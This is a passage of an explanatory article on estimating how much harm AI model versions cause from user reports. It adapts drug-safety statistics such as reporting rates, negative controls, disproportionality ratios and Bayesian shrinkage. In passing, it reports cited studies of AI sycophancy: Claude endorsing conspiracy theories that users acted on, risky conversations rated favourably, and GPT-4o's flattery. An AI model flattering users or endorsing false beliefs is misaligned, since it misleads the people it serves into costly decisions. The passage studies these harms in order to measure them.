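A relative risk of 1.4 could mean 14 harms per million instead of 10, or 14% of conversations instead of 10%. Proposition 3.4 gives a minimum for the harm rate itself. It takes two quantities for the group, T and F. T is the probability that a harmed member files a report, divided by the average number of reports per person in the whole population. F is the same quotient for an unharmed member. Then:

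harm rate of G ≥ (β − F) ÷ (T − F)

This result is a rearrangement of the identity from the start of the section. Dividing both sides by the population's average gives an overrepresentation of F + h × (T − F), and solving for h gives the result. In the paper's example, β is 1.5, F is 1 and T is 2, so the harm rate is at least 50%.

The proposition requires T to be larger than F, so that harm makes a person more likely to report. It also requires values for both, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports alone can't supply them.

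When harm is rare, small errors in these values can greatly change the estimate. The version of B that does twice the harm receives 25 reports per million conversations. If an investigator knows that 15 of them are false and that people report 5% of harms, they can divide the remaining 10 by 0.05 to get the correct answer, 200 harms per million. If they assume 20 false reports instead, the estimate falls to 100, the same as for A, and if they assume 25, it falls to zero.

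### Replacing groups with versions

Dai and colleagues do not compare model versions. The algebra still works if G stands for all conversations with version B, but it then depends on different assumptions.

The method requires knowing G's share of the population. When G is a model version, this is the version's share of all conversations. Each report must also identify its group. Users know their own age and sex, but they rarely know which version they used.

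The limit on reporting differences, b, also means something different for versions than for demographic groups, because the people being compared use different products rather than the same one. If a company assigns users at random to A or B during the same weeks, both versions have similar users, and a limit near 1 is reasonable unless one version's harms are easier to notice. If B replaces A, b must also cover any change in people's willingness to complain between the two periods. Users of a version fine-tuned for nurses may recognise a wrong dose that other people would miss.

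Another problem is that the method compares B with an average that includes B. If B handles 90% of conversations, its overrepresentation can't exceed 1.11, even if every report is about B. The method is therefore weakest for a new version that handles nearly all of a product's traffic.

The share of cases that people report can differ widely between products, even when the harm is the same. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) compared reports to VAERS with the number of cases found through a separate monitoring system. VAERS received reports of 13% of the cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after the influenza vaccine, but 76% after the 2009 H1N1 pandemic vaccine. Publicity about the pandemic may partly explain the difference.

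Suppose two AI versions had equal use and equal harm, no false reports, and reporting rates of 13% and 76%. The second would receive 85% of the reports, an overrepresentation of 1.71. With b at 1.25, the investigator would wrongly conclude that its risk was at least 37% above average.

### How much harm goes unreported?

Most side effects of medicines never reach a reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. That range is equivalent to one report for every 6 to 50 side effects, approximately.

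Serious harm can go unreported. In general practice, the median share of drug reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for more serious reactions. In hospitals, it was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national programme received reports of 4% of 674 cases. But in an Australian study at a single centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

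Some people don't know that they can report. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions* describes a review of 21 studies in which patients were unaware of the reporting systems or confused about how they worked. Those who did report often wanted to spare others the same experience. A chatbot's report button is easier to find than a regulator's form, but to report a later injury, users still have to connect it with the conversation.

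Some studies measure how often AI users give feedback, but none of the figures here is a reporting rate for harm. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and rated something in about 2% of conversations. Those figures include praise, and their denominator includes all the turns in which nothing went wrong. Ratings also carry little detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites earlier work that found user feedback to be noisy, sparse and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer.

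Written comments from doctors are more informative. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang et al., 2025) analysed feedback on an AI scribe in a large US hospital system. Doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93%. If every comment concerned a reportable error and the scribe made such errors in 10% of appointments, doctors reported errors in 9.3% of the affected appointments. If it made them in half of all appointments, the reporting rate was 1.9%. The study did not measure how often the scribe made errors, so we can't tell from its data which rate is closer to the truth.

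A few doctors wrote most of the comments. Of the 470 who used the scribe, 415 sent none, and one sent 151, almost a third of the total. After the team removed comments unrelated to safety, 17% of the rest were about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. They are therefore poor evidence that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. A company should count the people who report as well as the reports.

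Silence was also hard to interpret, because a doctor could correct the scribe's note and move on without telling anyone.

### Harms that victims cannot notice or report

The methods so far assume that a harmed person is more likely to report than an unharmed one (s > f), which is false for some harms. If s equals f, the harm rate drops out of the identity, and a version that does twice the harm receives the same number of reports on average. If the harmed users are pleased with the conversation, s may be lower than f, and more harm then leads to slightly fewer reports.

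Distorted beliefs are one example. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found a severe risk to users' beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The raters were self-selected, and a risk of distortion is not proof that it happened. Still, ratings could hide this harm, as they may have done with GPT-4o's flattery.

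The team also found about 50 cases in which users had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Some lost money or ended relationships, but most still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain. In another group of about 50, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it immediately and could have filed a report. If a new version did both kinds of harm more often, the increase in reports would probably come mostly from the drafted messages.

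Gradual dependence is also hard to measure from reports because it may not arise in any one conversation. A user who keeps asking a chatbot whether to shower or eat first gets a harmless answer each time. Sharma and colleagues found heavily dependent users who were distressed about message limits and lost conversations, so their complaints might be about having too little access to the chatbot. A company that ignored these complaints would lose one of the few visible signs of dependence, although it would misunderstand them if it counted them as reports of harm.

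Bias is hard to notice without a comparison. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request may think she received good advice, because she can't see that it would have suggested more to a man with the same experience. Dai and colleagues make this point about lending, where a rejected applicant doesn't know how the bank treated similar people. But the applicant at least knows about the refusal, and if people report their refusals, someone can compare the groups, which can reveal bias.

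Other victims never use the system. In the Claude study, some users asked for a verdict on their partner and ended the relationship after the chatbot called the partner "abusive" or "narcissistic". If the verdict was wrong, it harmed the partner, who may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A patient may also not know that an AI scribe recorded the wrong dose.

Dai and colleagues suggest in their proposal for aggregated reporting that relatives and affected non-users could be allowed to report. This would help the brother of the woman with epilepsy, but not people who don't know there is anything to report.

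### Ways to estimate the reporting rate

The most direct way to estimate the reporting rate is to count harms without relying on reports, as the vaccine researchers did. A company could randomly sample conversations and have people judge whether each was harmful. It could then multiply the fraction judged harmful by the total number of conversations to estimate all harms, and divide the number of true reports by that estimate to get the reporting rate.

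Such an audit needs a large sample when harms are rare. A random sample of 100,000 conversations with version A would contain about 10 harmful ones. A count of 10 is compatible, given chance variation, with a true harm rate between about 48 and 184 per million. With 50 true reports from 10 million conversations, the reporting rate could then be from 2.7% to 10.4%. An audit of the same size for the version of B that does twice the harm would find about 20 harmful conversations, and the difference between the two counts is less than two standard deviations.

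An automated classifier can search far more conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, but it makes its own errors. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, a million conversations will produce about 1,000 wrong flags and, for version A, at most 100 correct ones. Human reviewers could check the roughly 1,100 flagged conversations, but they would not see the harms the classifier missed. The company can also sample more heavily from subjects such as health and relationships, where the Claude study found more risk, and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate.

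An audit large enough to measure each version's harm rate would make reports almost unnecessary for harms visible in the transcript. A smaller audit can still show whether the ratio of reports to actual harms has changed substantially. Neither would detect harms that occur outside the conversation, such as the woman's seizure.

Surveys can find some of the harms that users don't report. A company could ask a random sample of users whether a conversation had led to harm and, if so, whether they had reported it. Among those who say a conversation led to harm, the share who reported it is an estimate of the reporting rate for harms that people noticed and remembered. The survey would miss dependence or bias that users did not recognise, and people with a bad experience may be more likely to answer.

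The hospital system also surveyed its doctors and analysed 428 responses from 279 of them, though most used a different company's scribe. The survey collected praise as well as complaints, and some doctors thought the scribe reduced mistakes, which comments about individual errors would rarely show. The survey was not designed to measure reporting rates, but a similar one could include questions about errors that doctors corrected but did not report.

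Another option in the aggregated-reporting proposal is to verify a sample of reports. Reviewers read the transcripts, contact the reporters if necessary, and estimate the share of reports that are true. This can correct for false reports, but it can't separate harm from willingness to report. In the invented example, all three versions of B have 100 true reports, twice as many as A, but only one of them does more harm than A. Verification estimates only the product h × s, so the company still needs an audit or survey to separate h from s.

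Companies could also use signs of dissatisfaction that don't depend on a decision to report. *Reading Between the Lines* analyzed the sentiment of the programmers' next message after each AI response. This was possible in about 67% of conversations, while ratings were available in 2%. The method would probably work well for detecting failed code but badly for detecting dangerous advice that the user is grateful for. Dai and colleagues also point to research on residents' complaints to city services, where statistical methods may help estimate how reporting differs between groups.

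Payment could encourage more people to report, but it changes the quantity the company is trying to estimate. If the company introduced a reward on the day it released B, the number of reports could rise because of the reward alone. Rewarding only reports that prove true would discourage some false ones, if reviewers can identify them. In a 2025 workshop paper, Dai and colleagues begin to model how to reward useful reports and how to draw conclusions from people who are not a random sample of users. They describe the paper as work in progress, with a general model and a few simple examples, so it doesn't yet give a company a tested way to set rewards or correct a report count.

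## Why can complaints rise when the version has not changed?

Complaints about an unchanged version can rise because its users become more willing to complain or because different people start using it. Either change distorts a comparison between versions A and B, and releasing B often causes such changes. Journalists write about the new version, new users try it, and the company may redesign the app or retire an older model on the same day.

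### Rising standards

The best evidence that people can change their judgement of an unchanged model comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models with fixed versions, either dated releases that a vendor promises not to alter or models whose weights are public. They left out models listed under names such as "gemini-pro", because a company can put a new model behind such a name.

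For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters still ranked the models in much the same way. When they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. That fraction showed no trend in 2024, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. (The fraction had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes.) If voters had become careless, or if only the stronger models had deteriorated, the stronger model should have won less often.

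Both models in a pair could have gotten worse, or people could have started asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on narrower sets of votes.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
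| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |

In the rows for individual voters, the same people became harsher, so a change in who was voting can't explain the whole rise. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Answer length stayed stable, which is a rough check that nobody had changed the settings or system prompt while the weights were fixed.

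Chen and colleagues think people came to expect more as models improved. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. The explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because average model quality rose in almost a straight line, and anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well. It is also unclear from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws. Whatever the cause, it seems to work slowly, since voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model.

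The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT provides weaker evidence of the same kind. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that posts about ChatGPT not working as expected grew from 17% of requests for help in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025. Questions about how to use it, or requests for guidance, fell from 61% to 26%. ChatGPT changed many times in those years, so some of the complaints may have been justified.

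The Arena data are old, and they come from people who enjoy comparing chatbots. The site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office, and one person may count as several. The typical vote compared a pair of chatbots that was on the site for only about two months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping comparisons.

A bigger limitation is that these votes measure quality, not harm. Arena also asks users to vote on every comparison, while users of an ordinary chatbot have to decide to file a report. Someone who has become harder to please might report a clumsy answer, which would add a false report. Nobody has shown that such a person is also more likely to report dangerous advice.

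If harm reports drifted at the same pace, they would grow each month by about a tenth of their starting level. In the earlier example, version A drew ten reports a week and the alarm sounded at 16, which gave a false alarm in 4.9% of weeks. After three months of drift, the average would be 13 reports, and a harmless version would set off the alarm in 24% of weeks, rising to 53% after six months. But standards would rise too slowly to explain a count that doubles within days of a release.

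### Publicity

News coverage can increase complaints that quickly. It may prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have kept quiet about, and lead others to blame the product for something it didn't cause. Drug-safety researchers call this stimulated reporting, and several studies of one drug or a small group of drugs have found it. For example, after the FDA issued an alert about cerivastatin, one of the cholesterol drugs called statins, reports of muscle breakdown rose steeply for statins as a class.

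A broader study found much less. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs with FDA alerts. For 43 of them, it also compared the real alert with a sham date five quarters earlier, when nothing had been announced. Among these drugs, reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham dates, and by at least 50% after seven of each.

This is good evidence that not every warning causes a surge, but it doesn't show that an AI scandal would have no effect. The study compared the two quarters before an alert with the two after it, so a burst lasting a week or two could have been too small to show in the totals. The sham dates also came earlier in each drug's life, when growing use may have raised the counts that followed. Most of the study's authors worked for a company that sold analyses of the FDA's database, so they had a commercial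 interest in its reliability.

### Novelty after launch

New products may attract complaints because they are new. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how UK reports about seven anti-inflammatory drugs peaked at the end of the second year after approval and then declined. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were supposed to pay special attention to reactions in a drug's first two years, and this extra attention could have produced much of the peak.

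Newer data mostly fail to show the Weber effect, though textbooks still cite it. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, studied 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters and then stayed level. They declined significantly after the second year for only six of the 42 drugs with enough data. The study had no usage figures. Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, found no classic Weber pattern in report counts for 15 oncology drugs, or in reports per unit sold for the seven with sales data. According to *Diverging Safety Signals*, one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy fits the pattern.

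The term is also now used loosely. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* applies it to a series of reports that starts in 2004 and peaks in 2019, a pattern that has little to do with a launch.

Data on the arthritis drug iguratimod give some support for a launch effect. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used surveillance of all treated patients and found that recorded reactions were most frequent immediately after launch, then fell gradually. Closer attention to a new product could explain this pattern, but the manufacturer also introduced precautions that reduced actual reactions.

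After a request for reports, the number of reports may rise gradually rather than suddenly. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, studied 11 medicines that the EU had listed for extra monitoring. They found no immediate jump in reports for any of them but detected a gradual increase after listing.

None of these studies shows how long novelty affects complaints about a chatbot, but the period is probably days or weeks for a product that changes every few months. Weber wrote that only reports of mild reactions declined, while serious ones arrived at a steady rate. A company could test whether the same is true of chatbots. If it is, a launch would inflate complaints about tone more than reports of seizures, and the company should count the two separately.

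### The report button, the users and their tasks

A company can suddenly change the number of reports by changing how people submit them. Arena added its "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, five days after its public vote log begins. Chen and colleagues started their count on 1 May so that the button's introduction would not look like a sudden rise in dissatisfaction. In Germany, reports about drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) rose between 2017 and 2018. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes this to new rules that required companies to forward non-serious reports. Similar increases in reports about other drugs came mostly from consumers and non-serious cases.

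Redesigning the page around a button may matter less. Chen and colleagues examined 11 major changes to Arena's voting page and found that verdicts shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down. The average shift was the same size at 36 dates without a major change.

A change in the mix of tasks can raise the complaint rate even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose medical conversations produce 60 reports per million and all others produce 10. If 10% of conversations are medical, the overall rate is 15 per million. If the medical share rises to 20% because a hospital group signs up, the overall rate rises by a third, to 20 per million, although the version is no worse at either kind of task. More people may be harmed in total, which the company should want to know, but returning to the old version wouldn't help them.

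On Arena, harder or different prompts explained little of the long-term rise. The rise was still 1.57 points a month after adjustment for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty and for conversation length. A sudden influx of people is harder to rule out as a cause of rising complaints. On 7 August 2024, daily traffic rose from about 5,800 votes to 7,500, and "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs jumped by 8.7 points. A new top-rated model appeared on the site at almost the same time, so the jump may have come from the new voters or from higher expectations.

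### Campaigns, duplicates and automated reports

Organised groups can also produce a surge in complaints. Hoffman and colleagues mention that patient support groups and lawsuits can cause clusters of drug reports, but don't measure these clusters. There is even less evidence for AI systems. Discarding every cluster would be a mistake, because people also organise when a product has actually harmed them. The complaints about Claude Code in 2026 came in a wave, and Anthropic confirmed much of what users described.

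Duplicates cause false alarms even when the average number of reports stays the same. The 4.9% false alarm rate holds only if reports arrive independently, at an average of ten a week. If an average of five people a week each send their report twice, the average is still ten, but the count reaches 16 whenever at least eight people report, which happens in 13% of weeks. A script that files reports automatically can cause far more false alarms.

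The company can merge reports about the same conversation and count people instead of reports. It can also repeat the analysis without the most active reporters. On Arena, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, but leaving them out only reduced the monthly rise from 1.71 to 1.65 points. These checks work less well if a campaigner uses many accounts.

### Anger at the removal of an older model

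OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how much anger can come from losing an old model. Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT from 7 to 14 August, which they put at about 700 a day, compared with a three-year average of 125. (The dates they give cover eight days, which would make the figure about 612.) Three of the four most common subjects were complaints:

- 598 posts expressed frustration or hatred towards a version of the product.
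- 552 objected to the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control.
- 370 were about lost, deleted or missing conversations.

Some posts belonged to more than one group. Together, the groups contained 1,332 posts, or 27.2% of the total. That was more posts per day than the forum usually received on all subjects combined.

A test on the total number of complaints would have raised an alarm about GPT-5, but many of the posts give little information about its weights. People who missed GPT-4o could have been just as angry if GPT-5 had given perfect answers. Their posts could also include real failures of the new model, but someone would have to read them to find out. Reports of missing conversations sound more like a fault in the app.

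At least 406 of the 1,332 complaints involved emotional support or attachment, which an earlier estimate put at less than 2% of ChatGPT use. Some of the posts about missing conversations described grief. Removing GPT-4o may itself have harmed these users, and the company should record this as a separate harm. Restoring GPT-4o alongside GPT-5 would address it without changing GPT-5.

### Frozen references

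A frozen reference is an unchanged model that people judge during the same period as the model under study. If complaints about both rise together, the cause is probably something they share. Chen and colleagues tested this idea on 18 of the most frequently judged models. For each one, they:

1. set aside every pair that included the model
2. used all the other unchanged pairs to estimate how far "both are bad" had moved in each calendar month
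3. subtracted those monthly movements from the verdicts on the model's own pairs
4. measured any trend that was left

Suppose a model's share of "both are bad" rises from 15% in January to 22% in June, while the share for pairs without the model rises by six points. Subtracting those six points leaves a rise of one point for the model itself. This correction doesn't require knowing why the share rose for the other pairs, and the model's own faults can't affect it because the model isn't in those pairs.

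Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend, although their versions had not changed. The correction therefore removed most of the false alarms, but a company that relied on it would still have suspected three models.

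A company could adapt this to harm reports by keeping version A available to some users after it launches B. This is only a proposal, and it has several weaknesses. If A draws ten reports a week, that count will vary by about three from chance alone, so it can't reveal a drift of 10%. Reports about A also can't correct for anger or publicity directed at B by name. And users who know they have the old version may complain about not having the new one.

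A deployed version can also change while its weights stay fixed, as the Claude faults of 2025 showed. When Chen and colleagues checked the answer lengths of 40 supposedly unchanged models, only eight passed their strict test for stability. A stricter reference would be a set of saved answers that people judge again at intervals, because both the prompts and the answers would stay constant. But these judges might not be the people who file reports, and the two groups' standards could change differently.

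### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the change under investigation could not have affected. Suppose a company edits only the part of its system prompt about medicines, and reports about medication advice then rise from 10 to 20 a week. If the edit were harmless and nothing else had changed, 20 or more reports would occur in only 0.3% of weeks. But suppose reports about wrong travel directions, which the edit should not affect, also rise by 50%. If users have become 50% more likely to report anything, the company should expect 15 medication reports a week, and 20 or more would occur in about 12% of weeks.

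Finding a good control is difficult. New weights can change a model's answers on every subject, so after a full update perhaps only complaints about things like billing or login would qualify, and even those can mislead. In the Claude Code case, the bug that made Claude forget its reasoning probably also used up people's usage limits too quickly. If Anthropic had used complaints about limits as a control, it would have subtracted part of the evidence for the bug.

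Publicity can also increase reports of one harm without changing reports of the control. Hoffman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which FDA warnings about statins increased reports of the main known side effects without a general rise in reports about those drugs. Similarly, a newspaper story about a chatbot's medical advice might double reports about medication while complaints about travel directions, the control, stay level. The company would then wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

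### Concurrent comparison and earlier launches

If the company runs versions A and B on the same days, a redesigned report button or a general panic about chatbots should affect complaints about both. The comparison is fair only if similar people use the two versions for similar tasks, so random assignment helps. Random assignment does not remove the effect of novelty, because only B is new to users.

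Publicity about one product can raise or lower the number of reports about others. The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes a "ripple effect", in which attention to one drug increases reports about others in its class, as happened with cerivastatin and the other statins. If a scandal about B makes users suspicious of A too, the difference in reports between them shrinks and a real problem may be harder to see. In the other direction, German reports about ADHD drugs fell between 2021 and 2022, possibly because people were reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines instead. A and B also can't be compared concurrently if the company withdraws A when it launches B.

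The company can then compare B's first days with the first days after earlier launches. Hoffman and colleagues similarly lined up their 62 drugs by quarters since approval. This comparison allows for an ordinary burst of complaints about a new product, but launches vary widely. On Arena, verdicts on unchanged pairs moved by −1.3 to +8.7 points around the arrival of five new top-rated models. An earlier launch may also have been harmful. If the company counts the GPT-4o update of April 2025 among its normal launches, the next harmful release will look less unusual.

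Most companies also have too few launches to compare. If a company has five earlier launches, and B is harmless and its launch is otherwise like them, B has a one in six chance of drawing more complaints than any of the five. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would need 19 earlier launches, and the oldest would probably date from a time when users expected much less.

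## How can one version's reports be compared with those of others?

A company that knows how much people used each version can compare reports per conversation. An outsider usually has only the reports, so they have to compare the share of each version's reports that concern a particular harm. That share also depends on how many reports people make about other problems, so it is weaker evidence.

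### Comparing rates when usage is known

In the earlier example, versions A and B each had 10 million conversations. A received 200 reports, or 20 per million conversations, and B received 250, or 25 per million. Dividing B's rate by A's gives a rate ratio of 1.25.

Two versions with the same underlying rate will seldom receive exactly the same number of reports. A standard test for two Poisson counts, the conditional binomial test, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large:

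1. Add the two counts, which gives 450 reports.
2. Find B's share of the conversations, which is one half. If both versions draw reports at the same rate, each of the 450 reports is equally likely to concern A or B.
3. B's count then behaves like the number of heads in 450 coin tosses, with an average of 225 and a standard deviation of 10.6.
4. Calculate the probability of 250 or more heads, which is about 1%.

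Statisticians call the test conditional because it takes the total of 450 reports as given. If both versions draw reports at the same unknown rate r, each version's expected count is r times its usage, so r cancels when the investigator calculates B's expected share of the total.

The earlier calculation put 250 reports about 3.5 standard deviations above 200 by treating 200 as the true expected number, which is reasonable when that number comes from a long history. Here, 200 is a single count that also varies by chance, so the gap of 50 is only 2.4 standard deviations. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio is exp(ln 1.25 ± 1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/250)), or 1.04 to 1.51. B's users may be filing anywhere from 4% to 51% more reports per conversation than A's.

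The same test works when one version is used far less. Suppose B had only 1 million conversations and 25 reports. The rate ratio is still 1.25, but B now has one-eleventh of the conversations. If both versions had the same underlying report rate, B would get about 20 of the 225 reports on average, and would get 25 or more about 17% of the time.

The result also depends on whether reports are counted per conversation or per message. If version B draws 25% more reports per conversation than version A, but its conversations have 25% more messages, both versions draw the same number of reports per message.

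### Comparing shares when usage is unknown

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take each drug, so they use disproportionality analysis to check whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. In effect, they use the drug's share of all reports in place of its share of all use.

Suppose version B has 1,000 reports, of which 50 concern harm H, such as dangerous advice about medicines. All other versions together have 9,000 reports, of which 200 concern H.

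| | Reports about H | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version B** | 50 (a) | 950 (b) | 1,000 |
| **Other versions** | 200 (c) | 8,800 (d) | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides H's share of B's reports by its share of the other versions' reports:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 5% ÷ 2.22% = 2.25

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. For every other complaint about B there are 50 ÷ 950 reports of H, and for every other complaint about the remaining versions there are 200 ÷ 8,800:

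ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (50 × 8,800) ÷ (950 × 200) = 2.32

A third measure divides the observed count by the expected count. B has 10% of all reports, so if H were unrelated to the version, the expected count would be 10% of the 250 reports about H, or 25. The observed count is 50, so the ratio is 2. This is lower than the PRR because the 250 reports include B's own, which raise the expected count.

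Both of the other ratios need a confidence interval. For the ROR, *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives the usual formula, exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)), which in the example gives an interval of 1.69 to 3.18. The formula for the PRR is exp(ln PRR ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d))), which gives 1.66 to 3.05.

Published PRR values are not always comparable. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) swaps the table's rows and columns and defines the PRR as B's share of the reports about H divided by B's share of all other reports, which gives 2.05 here. The swap does not change the ROR.

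There is no single threshold for a signal. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists two common rules. One requires at least three reports, or sometimes five, and a 95% interval entirely above 1. The other requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the four counts are from those expected by chance. B passes both rules, with a chi-square of about 27. But the rhabdomyolysis study, which searched for drugs linked to severe muscle breakdown, required more than 100 reports of the reaction for each drug, and B would fail that test.

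### What the ratio can and cannot tell

Usage cancels out of the ROR, as a little algebra shows. Dividing each count in the table by the usage of the version or versions it belongs to turns the counts into rates, and the ROR becomes:

ROR = rate ratio for H ÷ rate ratio for all other complaints

The other complaints therefore act as a negative control, as described earlier. If B's users become twice as ready to report everything, B's row changes to 100 and 1,900, but H's share is still 5% and the PRR is still 2.25. Comparing only the rates would make B wrongly appear to do twice the harm.

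The ROR's weakness is that a value of 2.32 can mean very different things, depending on B's share of all conversations. Suppose the company later reveals that this share was 20%. Then B received reports about H at the same rate as the other versions, and its ROR is high only because it received fewer than half as many other complaints per conversation. If the share was only 4%, B's users reported H six times as often per conversation as other users. The table is identical in both cases. A version that caused every kind of harm twice as often as the others would have an ROR of about 1 for each kind and would not stand out.

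For these reasons, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* advises against using these ratios to compare the safety of two drugs. The comparison would be fair only if both drugs had the same overall reporting rate and people made the same choices about what to report for each. Researchers who compared the ratios with relative risks from clinical trials and other studies found only a moderate to weak correlation, even for a restricted set of reactions. A PRR of 4 for version B and 2 for version C is therefore no evidence that B is more dangerous than C. The ratios are more useful for choosing which reports to read first.

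### Small counts and shrinkage

One report against an expected 0.1 gives a ratio of 10, while B's 50 reports against an expected 25 give a ratio of 2, but the single report is much weaker evidence. When the expected number is 0.1, chance produces at least one report 9.5% of the time, so a database with many versions and many harms will contain many version-harm pairs like this. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) gives a more extreme example. One report against 0.001 expected and 100 reports against 0.1 expected both give a ratio of 1,000, but the two ratios are not equally reliable.

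Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling each ratio towards 1, with a stronger pull when there is less data. A widely used measure is the information component (IC), which *Incretin-Based Drugs for Obesity* calculates as:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means the number of reports is as expected, and the ratio doubles with each increase of 1 in the IC. For the single report, the shrunk ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 instead of 10, and the IC is 1.32. For B's 50 reports, the ratio falls only from 2 to 1.98, and the IC is 0.99.

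The added halves come from a Bayesian prior, which is what the analyst assumes about the true ratio before seeing any reports. Here the prior is a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers, with shape 0.5, rate 0.5 and an average of 1. If reports are Poisson counts, the analyst updates the prior by adding the observed count to the shape and the expected count to the rate. The new average is the new shape divided by the new rate, (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5). Tan and colleagues use this prior to show that one report against 0.01 expected gives a ratio of 2.94, rather than the unadjusted 100.

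Even after shrinkage, the single report has a higher ratio than B's 50 reports. The usual rule therefore counts a result as a signal only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the IC is above 0, which corresponds to a ratio above 1. Under the gamma assumption, the interval for the ratio is 0.18 to 7.8 for the single report, which is not a signal, and 1.47 to 2.56 for B's 50 reports, which is a signal.

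This caution can delay the detection of a real problem. When 0.1 reports are expected, two or more occur by chance only 0.5% of the time, but the lower end of the interval is still below 1 after the second report, and a signal appears only with the third.

William DuMouchel's empirical Bayes method, published in 1999, estimates the prior from the database instead of fixing it in advance. It assumes that the true ratios come from a mixture of two gamma distributions. Usually, one describes the many pairs with a ratio near 1, and the other describes the few pairs with a higher ratio. The method fits the shape and rate of each distribution, and the proportion of pairs in each, to all the counts in the table. It then uses each pair's count to calculate the probability that the pair belongs to the high group.

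Suppose the fit puts 90% of pairs in a group with ratios close to 1 (shape 10, rate 10) and 10% in a group with an average ratio of 4 (shape 2, rate 0.5). With these invented values, the pair with a single report has a 22% probability of belonging to the high group, and its estimated ratio falls from 10 to 1.4. The pair with B's 50 reports has a 26% probability, but its estimate falls only from 2 to 1.8, so the pair with more reports now ranks higher. B passed both common rules for the simpler ratios, but it still wouldn't be a signal under the usual rule for this method, which requires the lower end of a 90% interval to reach 2.

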